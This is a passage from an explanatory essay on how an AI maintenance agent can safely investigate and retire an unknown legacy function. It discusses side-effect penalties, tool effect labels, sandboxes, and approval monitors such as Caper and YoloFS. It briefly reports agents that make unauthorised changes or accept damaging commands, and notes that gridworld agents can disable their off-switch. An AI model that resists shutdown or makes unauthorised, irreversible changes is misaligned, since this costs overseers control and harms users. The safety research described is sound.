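A time limit makes the question answerable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is always right must take roughly that long. The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much either, because a program with only 300 bits of memory can have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

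The theorems are not much of an obstacle with `adjust_batch()`. They rule out a method that works for every program, but a loop that compares some quantities with some limits is easy to analyse. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs also suggest that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. For the hard cases, an agent can answer "I can't tell".

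A more practical problem is that logs may not show what caused what. Suppose old logs show that the picking lists came out late on each of the 30 days when `adjust_batch()` ran. The function may have been slow and held them up, or a rush of orders may have both triggered the function and delayed the lists. If the function ran on every busy day and no quiet day, the logs fit both explanations equally well, and ten more years of the same pattern would not help the agent tell which is right.

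Existing records might show whether `adjust_batch()` makes the picking lists late. If the scheduler that runs it had crashed on one busy day and the lists were late anyway, the function could not have caused that day's delay. The times recorded within a single run might also show the picking-list program waiting for `adjust_batch()` to finish. Without such evidence, somebody has to change something and watch the result, preferably in a copy of the system.

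### When looking has effects

Investigation takes resources from the system under study. A query that reads six years of orders takes database capacity from today's customers, and some queries make other users wait until they finish. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that too much logging can slow a program down and make important messages harder to find. Adding one log line for each call to a function that hardly ever runs has almost no effect, but adding one for every order might have a large effect.

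Reading can also expose secrets. If the agent prints a whole configuration file to look for the function's name, the database password may end up in the agent's history, which the harness sends to the model with each later request and may save to disk. If the agent pastes sample orders into a support ticket, everyone who can read the ticket can see the customers' names and addresses. The agent can avoid most of this by printing only the matching lines and masking passwords and personal details.

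Some requests that appear only to read data also change the system's state. HTTP has separate methods for fetching and altering data, but programmers don't have to follow the distinction. Opening an address that ends in `/limits/reset` may empty a table. Reading a message from a queue may remove it, so that the intended recipient never gets it. Even running an old script with `--help` can start the whole job if the script has no help option. The agent should therefore read the code that handles a request before sending it, and use a read-only database account.

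The agent can also spoil its own evidence. If it calls `adjust_batch()` in the live system, even with an empty batch, the call will appear in the logs. A later session with no memory of this could take the entry as a sign that some program still uses the function, and keep it for another year. If the agent makes such a call, it should record the time and reason in the comment above the function.

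## Side effects and how to measure them

A side effect is a change the agent causes that is not part of its task, such as a misleading log entry from a test call. Deleting `adjust_batch()` to lower the storage bill could have a larger side effect, because the warehouse might start to receive 800-unit orders that it has no room for.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that harmful side effects can occur even when the agent's goal is exactly what its owner wants. Self-driving cars in Boston had the sensible goal of not hitting obstacles, but they stopped for seagulls that would not move, because they lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds. An agent may also see an effect without recognising it as harmful. A robot can detect the scratch it made on a wall and not know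 that anybody minds. Similarly, the agent might notice that orders now arrive in a different sequence but not know that the picking lists depend on the old one.

### The frame problem

Side effects are hard to prevent by listing what the agent should leave alone. The company could ask it to cut costs without deleting customer records, slowing down the website or changing the tax rates, but there would always be more to add. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) argue that writing out all such constraints takes a lot of work and gives brittle results.

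Avoiding side effects is related to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons by strict logic about a robot moving a box can't conclude that the walls are still the same colour unless somebody has stated that moving boxes doesn't repaint walls. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) explain in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that the frame problem is how to specify everything an action does not change, while avoiding side effects requires specifying everything the agent should not change.

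This is harder in an inherited system, because the list can't include a dependency that nobody has discovered. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past has the same limitation.

Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on changing things, whatever those things are. In its usual form, the agent tries to maximise

task reward − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *s* is the current state of the world, *s*′ is a baseline state to compare it with, *d* measures the difference between them, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that the baseline and the measure are separate choices, and that each can give the agent bad incentives.

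### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent found the system. But systems also change without the agent. If new orders arrive every minute, an agent that loses points for every difference from the original database has a reason to block them. Krakovna and colleagues call this kind of behaviour interference, and demonstrated it in a grid world, a simulated world made of squares. A conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a customer. With two of the three measures they tested, an agent using the starting state as its baseline took the sushi off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it.

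A better baseline might be the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to remove it. However, the agent is now penalized for the results of its own task for as long as they last. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A maintenance agent with this baseline might move the table of limits to cheaper storage, get credit for the saving, and then recreate the expensive table.

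Another option is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent has no reason to put it back. This stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. The usual fix is to compare the predicted results of acting and of doing nothing, with the agent idle afterwards in both cases. For `adjust_batch()`, the prediction would have to run until the end of December and include any year-end job.

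Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe a case in which this repair fails. An agent has to open a door to go to the store, and unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted breakage as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so it gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, which gives it a reason to close the door.

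But the same incentive led the agent to put the other vase back on the belt. An agent that compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted has a reason to undo everything it has changed, including the results its owner asked for as well as its mistakes. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) concluded in *SafeLife 1.0* that every baseline has a disadvantage, and later work has not removed this conflict.

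### Four ways to measure a change

The most direct measure of side effects counts how many things differ from the baseline. It gives the same score to moving a box and to wedging it permanently in a corner. In code, it would score deleting 40 lines of comments the same as deleting the 40 lines of `adjust_batch()`.

Reachability measures ask what the agent can still bring about. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. In the simplest version, which ignores how long the journey takes, this is the probability of getting there at all. One possible penalty is 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′), the difficulty of returning to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

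*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

The sum runs over every possible state *x*, and |*S*| is the number of states. The result is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

Suppose only two things in the ordering system can change, the function and its table, and each is either present or permanently deleted. That makes four possible states, and the agent can initially reach all of them. After it deletes the function, it can reach only two, and after it also deletes the table, only one. The simpler penalty is 1 in both cases. Relative reachability gives 0.5 for deleting the function and 0.75 for deleting both. If the agent keeps a copy of everything, all four states remain reachable and the penalty is zero.

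Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Under their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it loses points for changing how well it could. For an action *a* in state *s*,

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

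Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued only that goal, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent maximises its task reward minus the penalty multiplied by a weight *λ*.

The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that avoids being shut down can achieve far more on almost every goal than one that accepts it. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from resisting shutdown.

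Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method starts from the observation that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place later. It gives the agent extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

extra reward = *β* *D*(*s*) Σ *F*(*i*) *V*ᵢ(*s*, *s*′).

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task will be *i*, and *D*(*s*) is 1 when the current task ends and a smaller constant before that. In a predictable world, if the agent could complete task *i* in *n* steps from the current state and *n*′ steps from the baseline, *V*ᵢ is *γ* raised to the larger of *n* and *n*′, where *γ* is slightly less than 1.

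With *γ* = 0.9, a future task that takes two steps from either state is worth 0.81. If the agent's actions raise the number of steps from its own state to five, the value falls to 0.59. If the task would have become impossible anyway, the value is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

### Attainable utility applied to `adjust_batch()`

Suppose the agent has three auxiliary goals: sending invoices, printing picking lists, and keeping orders within the limits in the table. Each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. The saving on storage is worth 2, and *λ* is 0.5. The agent can delete the function and its table, or disable the function and keep a copy of both in a cheap archive. We can assume the two options save about the same amount.

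| Action | Invoices | Picking lists | Order limits | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 |
| Disable, keeping a copy | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

The agent disables the function instead of deleting it, because by deleting it the agent would lose an ability that it can keep with almost no effort. It makes this sensible choice without knowing why the limits exist.

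The result depends on the penalty weight. Turner and colleagues usually divide the penalty by the total value of the auxiliary goals, which is 30 here. Deletion would then score about 1.83 and disabling about 1.98, so the agent would still prefer to disable the function. But it would prefer deletion to doing nothing unless *λ* were above 6.

The 9 in the table describes what the agent could still achieve if it set out to enforce the limits. It would then restore the function at once. But an agent that is trying to cut costs may not restore it for months. If an 800-unit order of a restricted chemical leaves the warehouse in the meantime, restoring the function won't bring the chemical back.

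### Results in grid worlds and SafeLife

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested their method in five grid worlds, each with one opportunity to misbehave. "Yes" in the table means the agent behaved as its designers wanted.

| Version | Doesn't wedge the crate | Doesn't hit the person | Leaves the off-switch working | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Lets the person's pallet arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
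| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, penalising losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same, inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, 2018 version | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The 2018 version of relative reachability penalised only losses and used inaction from the start as its baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the other baseline and also penalised gains, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about whether it is better to measure goals or states. More surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. In one set of tests, five randomly generated goals were enough.

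The future-task method also did well in small worlds. The agent took the sushi every time without a baseline, but with one it left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in the worlds where the researchers could calculate the reward exactly. Larger worlds require a faster approximation, which was less reliable. An agent using it still caused about one side effect per attempt in a puzzle where an ordinary agent caused three.

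SafeLife, a harder test, is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread far. The agent earns points for building patterns or removing red cells. The side-effect score measures how much the agent has disturbed green cells, which don't affect its reward. Wainwright and Eckersley found that ordinary trained agents completed their tasks but did a lot of damage.

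In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress the agent's view into one number, and the goal was to make that number high. On the most chaotic of four tasks, the agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without the penalty and earned 11% more reward. On the task of removing red cells, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects, and a simple penalty based on the number of changed cells worked much better. That simple penalty did badly on the chaotic task because the agent trained with it usually earned no reward.

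### Can a measure protect a function nobody has identified?

Attainable utility preservation looks well suited to unknown functions because nobody has to tell the agent what they are for. However, it requires at least one auxiliary goal to depend on the function. This is easy to arrange in a grid world, which has only a few dozen states. Wedging a crate in a corner makes many of them unreachable, and a random goal will probably assign some value to those states.

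Parts of an ordering system are much less connected. `adjust_batch()` doesn't affect passwords, invoices or the company's home page. Suppose the designer uses 30 auxiliary goals, the default number in Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, and each independently has a 1 in 100 chance of depending on the function. The probability that none of them depends on it, so that deleting it carries no penalty, is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74.

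With 300 goals, the probability falls to about 0.05. But the SafeLife version averages the penalty over all the goals. If one goal out of 300 drops from 10 to 0, the average change is 0.03, which is too small to outweigh a task reward of 2. Summing the changes instead keeps the penalty at 10, but it also adds up trivial changes to the other 299 goals, which may leave the agent unable to do anything.

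The agent also has to know about the dependency, because the formula penalizes only the effects the agent predicts and doesn't find dependencies for it. In the 2019 grid worlds, the agent learned by trial and error, moving at random for the first 4,000 of 6,000 practice episodes, and the crates it wedged harmed nobody. According to the 2020 paper, an agent can still make serious mistakes during training. If the maintenance agent doesn't know that a scheduler runs `adjust_batch()` every December, it will predict that all its auxiliary goals stay at 10 after a deletion, and the penalty will be zero.

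Relative reachability does better in one respect: it penalises the agent for deleting the function even if nobody has identified it, because deletion permanently rules out every state that contains it. But it penalises deleting a forgotten temporary file for the same reason, and a measure that protects everything equally doesn't help the agent decide what to remove. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, but somebody still has to know which states those are.

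The most promising compromise is to choose auxiliary goals from the things the company may need to do in future. Turner and colleagues speculated in 2019 that a small sample of somewhat relevant goals would be enough to make an agent cautious. For the ordering system, these could include closing the year's accounts, recalling a product, recovering from a fire and passing an inspection of chemical sales. The agent can write this list before it knows which functions serve each goal, and its owner can add missing goals. The inspection would cover the legal cap even if nobody had connected the cap with `adjust_batch()`. The agent would still have to find out whether the company could pass the inspection without the function, preferably by testing this in a copy of the system.

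### Objections to penalising change

One objection is that people usually give an agent a task because they want something to change. An agent asked to make an omelette, for example, has to break eggs. Krakovna and colleagues reply that a suitable weight on the side-effect penalty would let the agent break the eggs but deter it from breaking a vase to take a shortcut, because the reward for the omelette is large and the reward for the shortcut is small.

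This reply depends on the designer finding a suitable weight. In 2018 they chose it for each grid world using a hidden score that reflected the designer's real preferences. A company would not have such a score. In 2020 they used the highest weight at which the agent could still complete its task, which a designer can find without knowing the side effects. But if the task is to move the whole ordering system to a new platform, the weight has to be low enough to permit the move, and a weight that low may also permit a lot of smaller damage.

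Penalising gains makes the objection stronger. If the agent repairs a fault and the value of the invoice goal rises from 10 to 14, it loses 2 points for the improvement. Krakovna and colleagues accept that this can get in the way of desirable changes. That drawback may be acceptable when the agent might resist being switched off, but penalising gains is a poor way to judge ordinary repairs.

A more serious objection for a maintainer is that these penalties can favour doing nothing while harm unfolds. Wainwright and Eckersley give the example of an agent driving a car, which might conclude that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel. Similarly, suppose somebody has entered the wrong numbers in the table of limits, and `adjust_batch()` is now cutting customers' orders to a fraction of what they asked for. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for stopping the function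 but not for letting it run.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that the agent didn't cause such an outcome, so it isn't a side effect. That seems like the right use of the term, but it means an agent with a perfect side-effect score may still be a bad maintainer. The company has to make correct orders part of the agent's task, so that the reward for preventing the harm can outweigh the penalty for intervening.

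"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for an agent that keeps a system running. If the agent starts the nightly backup itself, doing nothing means no backup runs tonight, so ruining the backup looks harmless against that baseline. A better baseline would be the normal maintenance routine with all unknown code left alone, but this requires someone to write the routine down.

### From penalties to labelled tools

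A language model with a command line has no list of every possible state and no learned values for auxiliary goals, so it can't apply these formulas directly. Some recent papers adapt the idea. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a similar penalty, calculated from the agent's beliefs about the world, among several goals that take strict priority over the ordinary task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the learned values with any scores that a program or another model can supply, and raise the penalty weight after bad outcomes. When mistakes show up quickly, this solves the problem of choosing a weight, but the damage from deleting a year-end job might not appear until long after the agent has moved on.

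Another approach is to count unauthorised changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as every successful change an agent makes that its user did not authorise. The researchers listed the authorised changes for 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, then ran 11 models on each. The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal.

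This count needs no baseline or penalty weight, but somebody has to define the boundary for every task. It also does not measure consequences. If the company has authorised the agent to delete unused code, deleting `adjust_batch()` counts as no damage, even if doing so removes the legal cap.

The most practical work to come out of this research labels tools by the type of effect they have. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses four labels, each with a rule. The examples here are from the ordering system.

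| Label | What the tool does | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates from its inputs alone | Convert a date | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Search the code for a name | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Disable a function and archive a copy | Read the current state first |
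| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete a function and its only copy | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

The choice between the last two labels depends on an action's consequences. Sending an email is destructive because the recipients will have read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. A separate label records whether running a tool twice has the same result as running it once. `adjust_batch()` would pass this test because an order already cut to 500 units stays at 500, but a function that took 10% off every order would fail because a second run would reduce the orders again.

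Labels help only if agents act on them. Before extra training, Kovalenko and Redchych's small, 4-billion-parameter language model took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. The training eliminated these violations with familiar tools, but much of this improvement disappeared when the model used unfamiliar tools from an online shop. Writing the labels into the tools' descriptions helped only a little. Larger models may generalise better.

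Many agents already receive labels of this kind through the Model Context Protocol, a shared interface between agents and outside tools. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), lists four optional hints: whether a tool only reads, whether it may be destructive, whether repeating it is harmless, and whether it deals with the outside world. The defaults are cautious, so an unlabelled tool counts as possibly destructive. The agent's software must distrust the hints unless they come from a trusted server, because a supplier can label a tool wrongly.

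*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no such hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from randomly chosen servers. An agent that followed the defaults would have to ask for confirmation before using most of these tools, and users who approve nearly everything would probably approve these requests too. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that the hints were widely used but too coarse. For example, they can't indicate whether another action would fully undo a tool's effect.

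The command line is the hardest tool to label, because the same tool can list a folder or delete it. A company can avoid this problem by giving the maintenance agent separate tools for separate effects. One tool could disable a function after saving a copy of its code and data, and another could delete the function permanently, but only after a person confirms. The agent could then disable `adjust_batch()` without knowing its purpose.

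## Experiments on a live system

If the code, documents and logs don't show what `adjust_batch()` is for, the agent can change something and watch the result. Such experiments can have side effects, so the agent should start with the kinds that put the fewest people at risk. The table lists six kinds, roughly in that order.

| Experiment | What it can affect | What it can miss | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
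| Characterisation tests | A test program | Which inputs occur in practice | Every branch of the code has run and new inputs bring no surprises |
| Run in a sandbox | A copy of the system | Anything outside the copy | The copy has been through every kind of day the business has |
| Run from a snapshot | Files and data the agent can restore | Effects that appear later | A change appears that the task doesn't explain |
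| Change for a small share of traffic | A few customers | Rare events | The changed group does clearly worse, or the planned period ends |
| Switch-off test | Everyone who depends on the function | Harm that nobody reports | Somebody complains, or the last date for a likely complaint has passed |
| Fault injection | Possibly the whole system | Faults that nobody thought to cause | Harm reaches a limit set beforehand |

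### Recording what the function does now

A characterisation test records how a piece of code currently behaves, whether or not that behaviour is right. Michael Feathers popularised the term in his 2004 book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*. Feathers (2002) had earlier called a set of similar tests a "test covering", which holds behaviour steady so that programmers know they are making one change at a time.

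ploeh blog's *empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes Feathers's recipe. The programmer runs the code in a test, asserts something about the result that is certainly false, reads the true result in the error message, corrects the test to expect it, and repeats the process. For `adjust_batch()`, the agent could submit an order for 800 units of a product with a limit of 500, and assert that the function returns nothing. The test would fail, and the error message would show 500.

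The results can also give clues to the function's purpose. Suppose one customer orders the same product on two lines of 400 units each, and the function leaves both alone. The function evidently limits each line, not the customer's total. A limit per line would make sense if the programmer wanted to protect a label printer from long numbers, but a legal cap on each customer should apply to the two lines together. The test makes a legal cap less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the programmer may have overlooked split orders.

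The tests don't show whether a behaviour is a fault. In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers recalls fixing an apparent bug early in his career, after which users complained because they had depended on it. He recommends leaving a test in place until somebody has established that the behaviour is wrong. The picking lists rely on the order of the rows, so the agent should record that order as well as the quantities. It should also label the tests as records of current behaviour, so that the next maintainer doesn't mistake them for requirements.

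### Running the function in a copy

In a sandbox, the agent can run the whole ordering system twice on the same orders, once with `adjust_batch()` and once without it, and compare the results. This can reveal effects on other programs that tests of the function alone would miss, such as a change in the picking lists.

The agent can also use a copy of the system to simulate the end of the year in an afternoon. It loads last December's orders, sets the copy's clock to 31 December and lets the scheduled jobs run. But if `adjust_batch()` ran last December, the database may contain only the quantities it had already lowered. The function would then find nothing to cut in the replay and would wrongly appear useless. To avoid this, the agent needs the orders as customers first sent them, perhaps from old emails or web forms.

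Invented orders are a less reliable test than real ones. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on testing changes in live services, explains that artificial traffic can exercise most of the code but not most of the states that a real system gets into. It describes an alternative called traffic teeing, in which engineers copy each real request to a test system and discard that system's replies. The agent could copy every order to a second system in which `adjust_batch()` is switched off, and customers would see only the original system's results.

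### Running a command from a snapshot

Most of an agent's commands run in its own working environment, where it may want to keep the results. If it saves a snapshot first, it can run a command, look at what changed, and then keep the changes or restore the earlier state. This is useful because the text of a command often doesn't reveal its effects.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a command programmers use to delete files the computer can easily rebuild. Each project defines the command for itself. In one project it deletes only those files, and in another it also deletes the source code and its history. Anyone who judged only the command's text would have to allow both or block both.

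*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a filesystem designed to let agents see and undo the effects of their commands on files. YoloFS stages every edit and deletion, which means it keeps them in a separate store. The agent sees the changed files, but the real ones stay as they were until the user accepts the changes, which the agent can't do itself. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent doesn't want those changes, it can return to an earlier snapshot.

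Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged the project. For example, a command that was supposed to check code for errors also deleted source files. The harmful code was sometimes in a readable script and sometimes in a compiled program, which people can't easily read. On an ordinary filesystem, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decoded the compiled program and asked the user before going ahead. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks.

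In the remaining three, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to another folder, then deleted the original. Claude mentioned the deletion but took it to be a normal part of deployment. The real files were safe because the changes were waiting for the user's approval.

An agent experimenting on an unknown function will probably have the same difficulty. If it sees `adjust_batch()` reduce an order from 800 units to 500, it still doesn't know whether the company wants that reduction. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. An unwanted change would be much harder to find in a live database where customers alter thousands of rows an hour.

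### Letting a separate model judge the effects

Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built, takes the judgment away from the agent that proposed the command. It works as follows:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with no network access.
2. It runs the command there, records what the command does, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It reduces the recording to a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output and reads of protected files. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes long, compared with 62.5 for the raw recording.
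4. A separate language model compares the report with the user's task.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

On 682 tasks from SABER, a collection of coding tasks that can go wrong in specific ways, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for the same agent with no approval system. The rates for the six existing systems that Wu and colleagues compared ranged from 14.8% to 21.2%.

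They also expanded the YoloFS set to 102 dangerous tasks and gave each a harmless twin with the same files, request and command but without the damaging code. The twins test whether a system also blocks harmless commands, since a system could prevent all harm by blocking everything. The table shows how the same judging model performed when given different information.

| What the model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
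|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every command ran) | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without observed effects, the model prevented a lot of harm by blocking commands readily, but it also blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins. Predicted effects led to 4 harmful outcomes, compared with 8 for observed effects, a difference that could be chance, but they didn't reduce the false blocks. With observed effects, the model blocked only one harmless twin.

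More surprisingly, the model did best when it saw only the command and its observed effects, with 1.0% harm and no false blocks. Perhaps the conversation made some of the damage look intended, as it did for the agent that accepted the deployment script. Withholding the conversation wouldn't be a good general policy, though, because every dangerous task here involved damage that the user didn't want. In real work, a user may ask an agent to delete something, and the model has to see the request to know that.

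Wu and colleagues also ran YoloFS on these tasks, and 35.3% of the runs ended in harm. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. A user who carefully reviewed the staged changes could have prevented some of this harm. But if the user is likely to approve nearly everything, review by a second model that has not been working on the task seems a better safeguard than letting the agent judge its own command.

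Caper observes each command only once, so it can miss an effect that depends on the date. A scheduled job that does nothing on 1 December but closes the accounts on 31 December would look harmless if the agent tried it on the earlier date. Moving the clock forward in a sandbox helps with this problem.

### State outside the sandbox

Restoring files doesn't restore a database on another machine. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, Planarian, designed to restore both when an agent's work has to be undone. It takes snapshots of the agent's files and running programs. For changes to outside services, it prepares compensating actions, which reverse earlier operations. For instance, before the agent edits a row in a database, Planarian saves the old values. To return to an earlier point, it applies the compensating actions in reverse order. If it can't prepare a compensating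 action for a request, it refuses the request.

This added only 1% to 3% to the time agents took on system and database tasks. The prototype handles compensating actions only for SQL databases, and its guarantee holds only if nobody else is changing the same data. That condition fails in a live ordering system. Suppose that at 10:00 the agent runs `adjust_batch()`, which cuts an order from 800 units to 500, and at 10:05 the customer changes it to 600. If the agent restores the old value at 10:10, the order goes back to 800 and the customer's correction is lost.

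When an agent restores a system, it should keep its own record of what it tried, or it may repeat the same mistake. Planarian leaves the agent's history in place and adds a note describing the restored state and the outcomes of earlier attempts.

### What nobody can roll back

Some effects, such as customers reading an email, have no compensating action. Refunding a payment doesn't undo the harm if the payment caused someone to miss rent. If a command reads a password and sends it to a stranger, deleting the local copy doesn't help, although the company can change the password. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command reads a sensitive file, rather than relying on undoing the command later.

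Even a test order can have effects outside the system. Google warns that artificial traffic sent to a billing system could lead credit card companies to charge real customers. A sandbox should therefore have no working email, payment or partner connections.

A sandbox without a network can hide an unknown function's purpose, because that purpose may be to contact another system. Suppose the important part of `adjust_batch()` is a message to a government office whenever somebody orders too much of a restricted chemical. In the sandbox, the message never leaves and nothing in the database changes, so the agent may conclude that the function does nothing useful. The agent should treat an attempted connection as a clue and look up the address. Caper's reports include failed attempts for a similar reason.

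Wu and colleagues suggest sending outgoing traffic to a recording proxy, which stores each request and returns a placeholder reply. The agent can then read each message, which might name the law concerned. But the function may behave differently if it depends on a real reply. For example, if it queries a supplier's system for the number of units the supplier will accept and gets a placeholder, it may take a path through the code that never runs in practice.

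A sandbox also leaves out people and physical things. The copy of the ordering system can produce an 800-unit order, but it doesn't include the warehouse clerk or the shelves. To learn whether such an order causes trouble in the warehouse, the agent has to ask the clerk or change something in the live system.

### Changing a small share of the traffic

The first live experiment on most services is a canary release, in which engineers apply a change to a small part of the service and compare it with the rest. If the changed part does clearly worse, they reverse the change. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives, but because it gets 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail.

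The comparison has to separate the two groups, since a 1% error rate across the whole service could easily go unnoticed. Google also advises against comparing the service before and after a change, because many other things change over time. If an agent disabled `adjust_batch()` at the start of the December rush and compared the next week with the week before, most of the difference it measured would come from the rush.

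A canary release works well for functions that run all day but poorly for ones that rarely run, because limiting the number of people the test can harm also limits what the agent can learn. Suppose the company gets 200 orders a day and 1 in 1,000 exceeds its limit. With 5% of orders in the test, or 10 a day, the agent would have to wait about 300 days for a 95% chance of seeing one affected order. With all 200 in the test, the wait would be about 15 days.

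Google recommends running a canary for at least as long as the service takes to process one unit of work. For a video service, that might be the time needed to convert one film. For a function involved in closing the year's accounts, it is a year. Splitting traffic between the old and new versions of that function also doesn't make sense, because the company closes its accounts only once a year.

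The two groups can also affect each other. If one oversized order from the test group blocks the warehouse, every customer's delivery will be late, and the two groups will look the same. The agent should also compare each group with a fixed standard, such as the share of orders that leave within a day.

### Switching the function off

A switch-off test disables the function for everyone at once. *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* (Microsoft, 2025) describes one that Microsoft ran on its servers nearly a decade earlier. The company was preparing to move its systems to the cloud and didn't always know who owned a machine, so engineers turned off the relatively inactive ones and waited for complaints. They found that about 15% of all machines were unused, far more than they had expected.

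Administrators usually decommission a server in stages. Red Hat's *What is your Linux server hardware decommissioning process?* describes a typical sequence: notify the people concerned, back up the machine, unplug it from the network for two weeks, cut its power for another two weeks, and only then remove it. The machine keeps running during the first two weeks, so administrators can restore it by plugging in a cable. In the article, a system administrator recalls often reversing the process because somebody needed a file at the last minute.

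Software can follow the same stages. The agent can first make the function return without doing anything, later archive the code and its table, and finally delete them. It should test the rollback before it starts, and control the change with a flag that nothing else has ever used. Knight Capital's accident began with a reused flag and one server that a technician had missed.

This four-week test is too short to detect many business functions. A job that runs once a year has about a 92% chance of falling outside a random 30-day window. Microsoft found that people needed some machines only a few days a month or in busy seasons. It now relies mostly on monitoring tools and a review every six months, and calls the original test crude.

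A switch-off test also depends on someone noticing the problem, knowing whom to tell, and wanting to tell them. The warehouse clerk may notice the oversized orders and blame the sales team. If the function enforces a legal cap, the first to notice its absence could be a customer who receives more of a restricted chemical than the law allows and has no reason to complain. When a function may prevent this kind of harm, the agent should check the outcome directly, for example by listing every order above the old limit each day. The agent must still decide separately whether the test is worth the risk of irreversible harm.

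### When nothing breaks

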